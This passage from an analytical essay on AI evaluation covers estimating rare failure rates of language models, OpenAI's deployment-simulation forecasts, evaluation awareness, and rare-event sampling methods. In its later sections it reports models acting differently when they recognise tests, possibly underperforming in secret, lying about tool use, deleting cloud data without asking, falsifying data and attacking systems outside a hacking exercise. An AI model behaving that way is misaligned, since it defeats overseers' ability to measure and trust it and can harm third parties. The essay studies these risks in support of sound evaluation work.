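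Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot get around this. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix faults, also require too much testing. Separate teams can instead write several versions of a program, so that the others can compensate if one fails. This makes extreme reliability easier to claim only if the versions fail independently, an assumption that Butler and Finelli considered problematic.

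Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that an assessor who knows only that a system has run for some time without failure should expect only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failure. With a flat prior and n clean runs, the chance that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over one half. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

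Evaluators of language models can run many tests at once, so 3 million runs may be feasible even though 3 billion flight hours are not. But models are also used many times, and a bound of one in a million still allows up to 1,000 expected failures in a billion uses.

Strigini and Povyakalo's θ, the probability that the failure rate is zero, offers a partial solution because the chance of never failing is at least θ, however long the system runs. They argue that good evidence for 90% confidence that an aircraft's software has no catastrophic faults is enough to meet the requirement that such failures not be expected during the life of the whole fleet. They add that the public would still want a limit on the failure rate in the 10% of cases where the software does have such faults, which a feasible test can supply.

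### Sets of priors for language models

Conservative Bayesian inference belongs to a family of methods called imprecise probability, which represent uncertainty as a set of distributions and report the range of answers they give. In Example A, an evaluator who can say only that m is between 50 and 500,000 would report a pooled estimate between 0.021% and 0.147% after three failures, and between 0.0005% and 0.020% after none.

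*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI evaluation. Its example is a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. A single Beta prior with a = b = 2 gives an estimate of 0.36. Letting a and b each vary from 1 to 3 gives a range of estimates, which the paper prints as 0.31 to 0.38, but the most extreme of these priors give 0.29 and 0.43.

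Their method, HIP-LLM, divides a model's uses into domains such as coding, and each domain into subdomains such as coding in Python. Results from one subdomain influence the estimates for others in the same domain, as in the hierarchical models for pooling, but don't influence the estimates for other domains. The method then weights each estimate by how often that kind of use occurs in the operational profile, and repeats the calculation for many priors to get a range.

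HIP-LLM can also estimate the chance that a model completes a given number of future tasks in a row. That chance falls quickly as the number grows. A model that succeeds at 87% of tasks has about a 25% chance of completing ten in a row.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks, BoolQ and RACE-H. GPT-4o answered 91% of BoolQ questions correctly but only 55% of RACE-H questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. GPT-4o's weighted score is about 87% if RACE-H questions make up 10% of the reading tasks, and about 59% if they make up 90%. The same change lowers Sonnet 4.5's score only from 89% to 85%. A single average is therefore fairly accurate for Sonnet 4.5 whatever the mix of these tasks, but not for GPT-4o.

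The arithmetic is sound, but the claim about GPT-4o needs checking because the table contradicts the paper's description of its estimates. GPT-4o has the lowest RACE-H score of the four models in the table, but the description ranks it second on that benchmark.

One simulation compared HIP-LLM with other methods, using a known success rate of 58.6%. With 100 to 1,000 results per subdomain and the correct operational profile, HIP-LLM's median estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, depending on the prior. The hierarchical method from the UK AI Security Institute gave 57.5%. Both methods' 90% intervals contained the true rate, and HIP-LLM's was about a fifth wider. With ten times as much data, some of HIP-LLM's printed medians lie outside its own 90% intervals, which is impossible, so those results can't be used to compare the methods reliably.

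None of these experiments involved rare failures, since the models failed in roughly 10% to 60% of the tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also had no data on actual use and used benchmark sizes to approximate the operational profile. They limit the method to separate tasks in fresh sessions and exclude agents that carry memory from one step to the next, though many of the most worrying uses involve such agents.

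The top of HIP-LLM's range is also not a worst case in Bishop and colleagues' sense, because the set includes only priors of a certain smooth shape. That excludes the worst prior in conservative Bayesian inference, which has all its probability at two points. In example B, if the untested uses form a separate domain, the benchmark results would not change the estimate for them. That estimate would depend entirely on the priors the evaluator allowed, just as the coverage bound depends on the experts' ceiling.

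### Are the bounds too wide to use?

One objection is that a worst case is nearly always alarming, so it cannot help anyone decide. The worst prior also depends on how many tests somebody plans to run, and nobody's opinion about a model should. With θ = 0.9, the worst prior puts all the doubt at a failure rate of about 0.05% with 2,000 clean runs and about 0.005% with 20,000.

Defenders can accept the second point, because they don't claim that anyone holds the worst prior. They use that prior to find an upper bound that applies to every assessor who shares the stated beliefs. If the bound is low enough, those assessors can agree on the decision even if they disagree about everything else.

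When the upper bound is too high, an assessor can try to lower it by adding prior beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (2016) excludes priors that seem generally unreasonable and gets values that look potentially useful, though it doesn't claim they are realistic. Each added belief needs its own justification, and an assessor who keeps adding them until the bound is acceptable is still guessing, but less openly. A bound that remains high can still serve as a warning to regulators about claims that rest on weaker reasoning, as the thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* suggests.

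A bound can also guide a decision by showing what else would have to change. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its emergency shutdown software had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but industry experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that a failure rate of one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler hardware backup that engineers could make a stronger claim about. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and tests after the licensing supported it with high confidence. Supporting a claim of one in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes 4,602 demands without a failure, while one in 10,000 would have taken about 46,000.

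A blended estimate for the software might have hidden the disagreement. The weaker bound drew attention to the backup system, which mattered more to the plant's safety than further argument about the software's true failure rate.

An AI developer has similar choices in example B. If the highest acceptable failure rate is 1%, the bound of 0.806% is low enough, provided the experts' ceiling holds. If the limit is 0.6%, more benchmark runs can't lower the bound enough, but the developer could block half of the untested uses. The benchmark would then cover 75% of the remaining uses, and the bound would fall to about 0.51%. If the limit is one in a million, even a release restricted to the covered uses would need 3 million clean attempts instead of 30,000.

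The bound is a poor way to choose between two models with the same expert ceiling, because their bounds will be nearly equal even if one fails far more often on the benchmark. An evaluator needs best estimates to compare them. The 0.01% figure for a restricted release is reliable only to the extent that the benchmark's attempts match what users do within the slice.

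## Do benchmark rates carry over to real use?

All four positions apply failure rates observed in tests or earlier use to a new case. This works only if the new case is exchangeable with the tested ones, like a random member of the same class, and no sample size can guarantee that. If users in example B phrase the benchmark's kinds of request in ways that make the model fail in 0.05% of attempts, the bound of 0.01% is wrong, and more benchmark attempts without a failure would lower it further below the true rate.

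Tests often differ from real use because evaluators deliberately pick difficult cases. OpenAI tests its models on Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares the results with the models' later behavior in real use. GPT-5.2 produced harassment on 19% of the Challenging Prompts in the harassment category, but in only 0.056% of its responses to users.

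A low benchmark score is easier to mistake for a forecast of real use than a high one like the 19%. GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, but users still got about 11 unacceptable answers of this kind per 100,000 responses. None of the four models in the study produced extremist content on the difficult prompts, but in real use their rates ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses.

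### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI propose taking test cases from actual use, a method they call deployment simulation. They randomly sample user messages from recent conversations with the current model and cut off each conversation after the sampled message. The unreleased model then writes the next response. GPT-5 Thinking checks each response for a list of unwanted behaviours, and the share of responses that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is in use, GPT-5 Thinking checks a sample of its real responses for the same behaviours.

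The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 behaviours on the list, 11 are kinds of harmful content, and the rest include lying about tools and inventing facts.

The sample excludes business accounts, API use, the coding product Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Even perfect forecasts would therefore describe only part of the operational profile, and an evaluator who wants a coverage bound needs a separate ceiling for the rest. If the grader misses some behaviour, the forecast and the measured outcome will both be too low, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

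### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

They compared the replay with two simpler forecasts. The first predicts a model's real rate from its score on the difficult prompts, using the relation between scores and real rates in the three earlier models. This forecast covers only nine categories. The second assumes that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did.

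| Behaviour (per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2's real rate | Difficult prompts | Replay | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | none | 198.2 | 206.8 |
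| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | none | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | none | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Over three releases, rates in the nine categories with difficult prompts changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model scored zero, so the scores gave no direction. For the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, which is not much better than chance.

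Williams and colleagues scored the forecasts of the rates themselves with a logarithmic penalty, which is a proper scoring rule. Forecasts from the replay scored better than those from the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories, with p = 0.047 for the average difference. They don't call this a confirmation, because they had to correct an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and the correction raised p from 0.006 to 0.047.

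The replay was more accurate than GPT-5.2's rate in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). That average depends heavily on a few common behaviours, and the replay would have done better if fabricated facts had been excluded. Both forecasts were badly wrong about extremism, but the behaviour is so rare that it hardly affects the average. The test is therefore weak evidence about which forecast is better for rare harms.

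The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over three releases. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and nearly any sensible forecast will reflect that. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

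Five of the replay's 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two and, worryingly, all five were too low. The worst was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

Chance cannot explain that gap. If the replay used about 200,000 conversations, the number available from GPT-5.2, then 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases, and the exact 95% interval is roughly 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. The real rate was eight times the upper limit. On the same assumption, about nine of the 20 real rates fall outside the replay's 95% intervals, where an evaluator would expect one. The intervals account for sampling error but not for differences between a replay and real use.

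### The environment and the conversations

A replay can differ from real use in two ways. Users may have different conversations with the new model, or the model may run under different conditions, for example with a search tool that returns other results. To separate these effects, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations after the release. Let F be the original forecast, R the rate in this later replay and A the actual rate. Then

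F/A = (F/R) × (R/A)

F and R use the same model and replay environment, so F/R is the error from the change in conversations. R and A use the same conversations, so R/A is the error from the environment. The two errors can partly cancel if one ratio is above 1 and the other is below.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that ran the replays and the software that serves users.

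This is encouraging for forecasts about similar models, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. It is weaker evidence about a model with new abilities, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models in the same product. The paper warns against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Old conversations also lack the requests that users think of only after a new tool appears.

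Real use also varies over time. The median variation within one model's period of use was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. The previous model's rate therefore depends on which weeks an evaluator measures. Williams and colleagues think using only the latest weeks would have improved their forecasts.

### How rare a failure can the replay detect?

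The study correctly calculates a detection threshold of 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000, for new kinds of misbehaviour, on the assumption that the auditors will notice any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

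But the 700,000 conversations took place after the release. By the same standard, a replay of 200,000 conversations before the release could reliably reveal only behaviours that occur at least once in 10,000 responses. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a much lower limit of one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replays would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time.

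The assumption about the auditors also has little support so far. Their automated audit would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, before release, but calculator hacking is only one behaviour and a fairly common one. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a case.

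### When the old rate is hard to beat

The broader evidence here is the older model's record, which was more useful as a forecast where the real rate changed little. The replay was more accurate than GPT-5.2's rate in only 3 of the 9 categories where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in 8 of the 11 where it changed by more. An evaluator can't use this split to choose a forecast, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change that much. The split also favours the replay by construction, since GPT-5.2's rate is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category in the second group.

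For Kyburg and Teng, the replay counts as evidence about the specific class only if the evaluator accepts that replayed runs are like real ones. If the evaluator does, then for lying about tools, GPT-5.2's interval of about 54 to 77 per 100,000 conflicts with the replay's interval of about 179 to 219. The specificity rule therefore selects the replay's interval, which contains the real rate of 206.8. But the rule cannot account for a poor replay, so for calculator hacking it selects 0.3 to 4.4 and discards the old rate of 11.0, which was much closer to the real 35.2.

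Without a replay, we would use Thorn's subset counts to estimate that GPT-5.4's rate is close to its family's. That estimate would have been good for the categories that changed little, but the rate doubled for hate and rose about fivefold for extremism. Wallmann's objection to Thorn would lead us to expect such differences.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the between-class spread, which pooling requires. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's rates was a factor of about 2.1, which corresponds to a spread slightly smaller than the rate. At example A's family rate of 0.02%, m would be about 6,000, close to the middle column of the pooling table. One release is weak evidence for this estimate, and most of the 20 behaviours are milder than the harms that worry evaluators most.

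The pooling formula needs a further correction because it treats all n test runs as real runs of the new model. The replay was typically off by a factor of 2.4. When chance is the only source of error, the standard error of the logarithm of a rate is about 1/√k after k failures. We would therefore expect an error that large after only one or two failures. An evaluator who enters 200,000 replays into the formula at full weight will trust them far too much.

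A supporter of upper bounds would add a safety margin to the forecasts. Multiplying every forecast by four would have put it at or above the real rate in every case except calculator hacking. But this margin was derived from those same real rates, so it needs to be tested on later releases.

### Later forecasts and older conversations

Such tests require developers to keep publishing forecasts and to repeat the same measurement after release to check them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, predicts about 8.6 responses with harassment per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. It also predicts a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in harmful responses about mental health. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts in its previous card, for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the replay method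 too much.

The GPT-5.6 card reports a median environment error of a factor of 1.2. It also compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so that errors common to both cancel. An evaluator could go further and multiply the old model's real rate by the ratio of the two replays. For hate, GPT-5.2's real rate was 17.8 before smoothing, and the replays gave 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The combined estimate is

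17.8 × 25.1/14.3 ≈ 31.2

which is closer to the real rate of 39.0 than either the old rate or the replay alone. For the nine categories with published figures, the median error of this estimate is a factor of about 1.25, compared with 1.5 for the replay and 1.4 for the old rate. I would treat this as a promising idea to test on the next release, since the calculation uses outcomes that are already known and extremism still comes out 3.5 times too low.

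The method also works with conversations that match real use less closely, but it is less accurate. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to real use, although the behaviour did not exist when people wrote those messages.

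The old chats contain hardly any behaviours connected with agents, and Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these behaviours were about 37 times those for others. A few extreme cases probably account for most of that figure, because the average error across all the misalignment categories was only 3.6. Still, old conversations seem to be tolerable evidence about ordinary chat but poor evidence about agents. Sheahan and Carroll also worked on the main study, so their work extends it but is not an independent replication.

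### When a model recognises a test

A test case can match real use in every respect the evaluator thought of and still be unrepresentative because the model recognises it as a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its failure rate will be lower in tests than in real use.

Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests as tests and never fails those, but fails the rest at a rate f. The observed failure rate is then (1 − a) × f. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in real use is f, which is 1/(1 − a) times the observed rate. The test therefore understates the real rate by a tenth when a = 10%, by half when a = 50%, and by a factor of 100 when a = 99%. This assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise tests it would otherwise fail and tests it would pass. If it is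 more likely to recognise the ones it would fail, the understatement is larger.

Conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, so the replays looked almost exactly like real use. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. They found such statements in 26.8% of the runs in a set of tests for scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays.

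Replays of newer models working as agents have been less convincing. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Part of the gap may come from differences between the models, since several older ones produced the original work and Astra may show more evaluation awareness in real use too.

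In the same replay, Astra had 34 serious violations, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer. That is decent evidence that awareness the models put into words does not explain the improvement. Unspoken awareness could still matter, and Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. In one test of following instructions about how to write reasoning, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI also admits in the card that it would probably not notice if the model secretly underperformed on purpose.

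One precise rate that may not carry over to real use comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (95% interval about 0.10% to 0.27%). But across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

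A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make the test overstate the danger. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, and in some runs Astra attacked open-source projects outside the exercise. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger in real use. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their limits. A model that makes this mistake could do the same damage in real use.

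An evaluator can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested with a fixed factor, because even the direction of the error may be unknown. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, because they may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks conventional testing before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

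## Can very rare failures be estimated from small tests?

Even when test prompts match real use and the model doesn't recognise them as tests, a small test can miss a failure because it is rare. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10 million takes 30 million runs without a failure, far more than the number of conversations in OpenAI's deployment simulation. Unless an evaluator can estimate such a rate from a few thousand runs, they can report only an upper bound, rather than an estimate to pool with other evidence.

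Several methods could extract more information from a small test than counting failures does. They use prompts that nearly caused a failure, an altered model that fails more often, or partial progress towards the harmful event. Each method also adds an assumption that the test can't fully check.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply when a user asks again. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore score each prompt by its elicitation probability, the share of the model's answers to it that show the unwanted behaviour. A test of 1,000 prompts may produce no failures, but it still gives 1,000 probabilities, and the highest indicate how close the model came to failing.

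Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. A test with 1,000 prompts gives an estimate of Q(100) and a less reliable one of Q(1,000). The worst of 100,000 prompts after release should have a probability of roughly Q(100,000), which the evaluator has to forecast. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into the score −ln(−ln p) and fit a straight line that relates the ten highest scores to the logarithm of n. For the probabilities themselves, the straight line means

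−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where the fit determines c and k. Every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. Then −ln Q has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Another fall of a third gives 6.1, so Q(10,000) is about 0.2%, and one more gives 4.1, so Q(100,000) is about 1.7%. If the test had put Q(1,000) at one in 20,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be only 0.6%.

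The curve's form comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three standard patterns, and the straight line corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues motivate this choice by analogy with how a language model's error falls during training. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

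The main test covered 19 topics involving dangerous chemical or biological substances, with 100,000 model-written prompts on each. The prompts were divided into small test sets and large simulated deployments. The test mostly measured the probability of a model producing one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating thousands of answers. The table gives the typical errors as factors, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

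| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | about 50 | about 240 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | about 6 | about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | about 20 | about 330 |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the largest extrapolation being from 100 prompts to 90,000, 72% were within a factor of ten. The typical error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

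The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A forecast exactly equal to Q(n) would be too low about 63% of the time, because the worst of n prompts exceeds Q(n) with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. The fitted line therefore tends to overestimate Q(n), which is the safer direction, but its forecasts are still too low too often to serve as upper bounds.

The method did better in a smaller, more realistic test. Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key piece of the dangerous information. Forecasts for the worst of up to 10,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for a forecast that repeats the highest probability in the test set. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test set to above 50% in the simulated deployment, the method predicted the rise 75% of the time. However, these prompts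 were much more likely to cause a failure from the start, which limits how large the error can be. If a forecast is 20%, the true probability can't be more than five times as high.

Jones and colleagues expect that the method could cover billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and they tested increases of less than a thousandfold. The fitted line also can't account for kinds of prompts missing from the test set. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a trick that gets around the model's refusals, a test set of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 has a 63% chance.

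The estimate is for further prompts from the same source, which in the main test was one model following one set of instructions. Jones and colleagues assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. They didn't study what happens if the distribution changes, and they note that real attackers may adapt to the model.

### Sampling from a more failure-prone model

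The extrapolation needs an elicitation probability for each prompt, and measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by counting takes tens of thousands of answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) need fewer answers because they use importance sampling, an established method for rare events. They alter a version of the model to fail more often, sample answers from it, and weight each answer to correct for the alteration.

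Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered one does. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge, itself a language model, rates the answer harmful, and 0 if not. With k answers x₁ to x_k from the altered model, the estimate is

(1/k) × [h(x₁) × p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(x_k) × p(x_k)/q(x_k)]

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and an altered model does so half the time, with each harmful answer 5,000 times as likely as before. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 are harmful and each counts as 1/5,000, so the estimate is (250 × 1/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. Its standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Sampling from the original model would need 5 million answers to be as precise.

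Real altered models don't raise the probability of every harmful answer equally. Suppose half of the original model's harmful answers are of a second kind, which the altered model gives only once in 100,000 answers. A sample of 500 answers will almost always contain none of this kind, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. About one sample in 200 will include an answer of the second kind, whose weight of 5 will push the estimate to about 1%, a hundred times too high. These errors cancel on average, so the estimator is unbiased, but an evaluator who takes one sample will usually underestimate the rate.

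Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by mixing the original model into the altered one and searching for the mixture that best reproduces the original's harmful answers. The search uses answers from the same family of altered models, so it can still miss a kind of harm that those models rarely produce.

In tests on small open models, Angell and colleagues' estimates agreed with ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The ordinary sampling took 10,000 answers per prompt, which is too few to confirm the rarest estimates. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%, and the comparison left out prompts that produced no harmful answers. For one prompt, they report a probability of five in a trillion, which no direct count supports.

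Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests with no added tricks. For each request, they first took one answer with the model always choosing the most likely next word, then 10,000 answers with the usual randomness. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
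| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge's errors. If the judge mislabels one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, it will flag 63% of requests after 10,000 answers to each, even if every answer is harmless. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

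Each estimate describes a class containing only one model's answers to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For example, one rewording of the prompt with an estimate of five in a trillion had an estimate of 0.15%. Reichenbach's advice would favour this narrow class only for a user who types exactly those words. For anyone else, the evaluator needs to know how the probability varies across the ways people phrase a request.

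If F(t) is the share of prompts whose probability of harm is at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. This is a mild test because the second group is little more than twice as large as the first. Their description also suggests that they split the data by wording rather than by request, in which case both groups contain versions of the same requests. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before they answer.

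### Reweighting prompts instead of answers

Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier used importance sampling on the prompts in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a random input makes a tiny language model, with one to four layers, choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They picked tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured using about 4 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually not have produced the chosen token at all.

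Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extends it into the tail. Both were better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling only works if it can find inputs that cause the failure. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A model with a secret trigger phrase would be similarly hard to evaluate with a method that has to find the phrase first.

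They also use a scoring rule that suits rare events better than squared error, which barely registers a tenfold mistake about a tiny rate. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This is a proper scoring rule, and it depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. The heavier penalty for low estimates suits someone who worries most about missed dangers.

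The results come from a setting much simpler than the one a developer faces in a release decision. Wu and Hilton defined their inputs by formula, with each token drawn independently, which is not how users write. They also point out that a developer could filter out a single dangerous token, whereas the outputs people worry about involve long answers or actions in the world.

### Multiplying the chances of near misses

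*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) returns to Wu and Hilton's problem and divides a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. This works when an extreme event can happen only if a milder one does. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are longer than 500 words, 10% of those are longer than 1,000, 10% of those are longer than 2,000, and 20% of those are longer than 6,000. The share longer than 6,000 words is then

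0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002

or one in 5,000. Each of the four factors is large enough to measure with a modest sample.

The hard part is sampling answers that have already passed the earlier thresholds. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) does this with a procedure called RARETRAP. The procedure starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that led to the most severe answers. It makes small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that takes the answer back below the threshold, until there are again 1,000 samples. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. Once enough answers pass the final threshold, their share gives the last factor.

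For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with medium reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 492 tokens to 1,022, 2,243 and finally 6,000. The last factor was 0.233, so the estimated probability of an answer of at least 6,000 tokens was 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 0.023%. The procedure used 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with that many prompts would have found fewer than one such answer on average. If the samples within each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need about 140,000 prompts to match it. The real error is probably larger, because the changed prompts resemble the ones they came from.

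In each of four comparisons with ordinary sampling, the average RARETRAP estimate fell within the exact 95% interval. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover.

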